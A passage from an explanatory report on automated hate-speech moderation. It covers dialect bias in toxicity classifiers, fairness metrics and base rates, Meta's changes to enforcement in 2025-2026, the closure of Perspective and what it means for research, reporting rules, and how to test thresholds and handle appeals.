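Separate thresholds also require the site to guess the writer's race, or at least the dialect of the post. Both guesses are unreliable when based only on the wording of a short post. Users could also imitate AAE to get the more lenient threshold. Asking users to state their race would be more accurate, but it would create a sensitive record that the site might leak or misuse.

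Setting separate thresholds for target groups is easier than setting them for groups of authors, because a hateful post often names the group it attacks. A site that misses too many attacks on women could lower the threshold for posts that mention women, without knowing anything about the authors. This would wrongly flag more harmless discussion of women, and it wouldn't help catch posts that imply their target without naming it.

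In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues used a standard called equality of odds, under which both the false positive rate and the false negative rate should be the same for every group. Even a classifier that meets this standard will usually have a different precision for each group, because precision also depends on the base rate, b:

Precision = b × (1 − FNR) / [b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR]

Suppose 1 percent of posts in one community and 2 percent in another are toxic, and the classifier has the error rates from the first example in both. Its precision is 19 percent in the first community and 33 percent in the second, so a flag is more likely to be a mistake where toxic posts are rarer. The site could raise precision in the first community to 33 percent without missing more toxic posts only by halving the false positive rate there to 1.6 percent, which would make the two communities'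 false positive rates unequal. When base rates differ, a classifier that catches any toxic posts can have the same precision, false positive rate and miss rate in both communities only if it never flags a harmless post.

The most important measure depends on how a site uses the classifier. A site that deletes posts automatically should track the false positive rate by dialect and the false negative rate by target group. Precision matters more where moderators read every flagged post. None of these measures can resolve whether a missed insult to men should count as much as a missed attack on a minority, a question that people inside Facebook have disputed.

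Besides adjusting thresholds, a site that finds a large gap should look for a model that separates hateful and harmless posts more reliably for the group it serves worst.

### What Meta has changed since 2025

In January 2025 Meta limited its automated searches for rule violations to illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on users' reports for less severe ones, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that the change reduced the number of hateful posts removed from Facebook and Instagram to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, from 7.4 million a year earlier.

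Meta says it cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by half, while the prevalence of violating content hardly changed in most areas. Mistakes could have fallen this much without the software getting better at recognising hate, because a company that removes half as many posts also makes half as many mistakes if the same share of removals are wrong. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, so some posts it would once have removed no longer counted as violations. This could have kept measured prevalence steady even if users saw more attacks.

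Relying on user reports reduces wrongful removals by software, but it leaves more of the work to the people under attack. It also works badly in groups whose members agree with the hateful posts and don't want to report them.

Meta has since expanded automation again, using more advanced AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta promises that a new system will replace existing ones only after it has consistently outperformed them in tests. The company says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, well beyond the roughly 80 languages it covered before, and recognize more slang and code words. People still write the rules and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

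The results in that announcement concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. Meta says its systems found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta gives no figures for hateful conduct, where the decision may depend on who is speaking, so success at recognising scams is weak evidence that the same approach can recognise a reclaimed slur.

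The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a June *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In November, according to Dupré, employees said that some moderation teams had shrunk to two thirds or half their former size and that users now had more difficulty getting mistakes corrected.

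A software fault can also affect a whole platform, whereas a human moderator who misunderstands a rule affects only the posts that person reviews. In its report on late 2025, Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

### Research after Perspective

Perspective closes on December 31, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service. The closure affects researchers as well as websites. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The rest either used it to filter training data or criticised such uses.

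Some of this work was hard to reproduce even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Anyone who compared an old model's published score with a new model's score from a later version of Perspective could have mistaken the change in Perspective for progress in safety.

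Nobody will be able to rerun these tests after Perspective shuts down, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check old results and compare new classifiers with Perspective on the same texts. The archive can't score new text, so further identity-swap tests won't be possible, and researchers won't be able to see how Perspective would have treated newly labelled AAE posts.

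The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same faults. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its "latest" version can change without any action by the user. Results from guard models are comparable only if researchers publish the prompt and the exact model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions, and human labels where possible.

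Perspective's many documented faults don't prove that it was worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published unusually detailed information, which made Perspective's mistakes easier to find. On the random tweets in HateDay, Perspective did better than the best open classifier in every language except German. Some small sites that replace Perspective with an open classifier may therefore get a less accurate tool, although a current language model could be better than either.

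### Reporting rules and the Oversight Board

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report error rates for their automated moderation. Meta moved to half-yearly reports in 2026 partly to match the Act's timetable for very large platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

An error rate is useful only if readers know what it covers. Meta's headline precision figures, which combine all its rules, could stay the same while precision for hateful posts fell. A report could answer the questions researchers have been asking since 2019 by giving the false positive rate for harmless posts in African American English and the false negative rate for attacks on each major target group.

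Other legal duties can encourage errors. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and Hartmann and colleagues describe it as part of the pressure that led platforms to automate moderation. A platform that faces penalties for leaving hate speech up, but none for removing harmless posts, has a reason to lower its threshold for removal. EFF recommends that lawmakers avoid requiring automated moderation, even indirectly.

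The Oversight Board's inquiry, announced on October 1, 2026, focuses on language models. The Board expects benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns that the models can be biased, invent information and misunderstand sarcasm and coded language. It has asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders should audit these systems.

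The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, so its advice should be better informed than outside commentary. But outsiders won't be able to check its conclusions about the system's performance unless Meta publishes the data behind them. Independent testing in general has become harder because platforms have restricted researchers' access to data.

### Testing, thresholds and appeals

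The evidence is strongest for testing a classifier on a site's own posts. The commercial audit, HateDay and the tests of language models all show that a good score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The site should measure false positives for each dialect and missed hate speech for each target group.

False positives are easier to measure than false negatives because harmless posts are plentiful. With 1,000 harmless posts in each dialect, a site could reliably tell a false positive rate of 3.3 percent from one of 6.6 percent. People who know AAE should label the AAE posts, or the test will contain the same kind of labeling errors as the early datasets.

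Missed attacks are much harder to measure. At HateDay's average base rate, a site would have to label about 14,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones. If one in ten hateful posts attacked a particular group, finding 100 of those would take about 140,000 posts. Small sites can't label that many, so they need functional tests such as HateCheck to look for obvious gaps, along with a smaller random sample to show how the classifier behaves on real posts.

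Choosing the threshold carefully can also help. In the commercial audit, the services often ranked texts better than their accuracy suggested. On ToxiGen, for example, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75 percent of the hateful texts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more, with some extra false positives. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

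Publishing the threshold lets outsiders reproduce a site's decisions and notice when its policy changes. The evidence for this safeguard is less direct, because nobody has shown that publication by itself reduces errors. Publication could help people evade a filter, but only a little if they can't see how their own posts score.

Appeals can restore a wrongly deleted post. EFF recommends that human reviewers decide them promptly and let users explain the context. Users could then supply information the classifier lacked, such as that a slur was a joke between friends. For the hateful content it acted on, Meta publishes how much users appealed and how much it later restored.

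These figures include only the mistakes that were discovered. If a fifth of the 3,267 authors in the first example appealed and moderators restored nine in ten of their posts, 588 posts would be restored and 2,679 harmless ones would stay deleted. If AAE writers appeal less often because they expect to lose, a low number of restored AAE posts could make the classifier look fairer than it is. Authors' appeals also don't address hateful posts that the classifier missed, so users need a way to challenge decisions to leave posts up.

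Human review before deletion prevents more harm than an appeal afterwards, because harmless posts stay up while they are checked. But a large site can't review every flagged post this way, and moderators may make the same mistakes as the software. Review makes most sense where the software is known to be unreliable and the author has much to lose, as with reclaimed slurs, replies that quote hate and descriptions of racism. A site that can't identify such posts automatically could review a random sample of its deletions in each dialect and stop automatic deletion in any dialect where too many were wrong.
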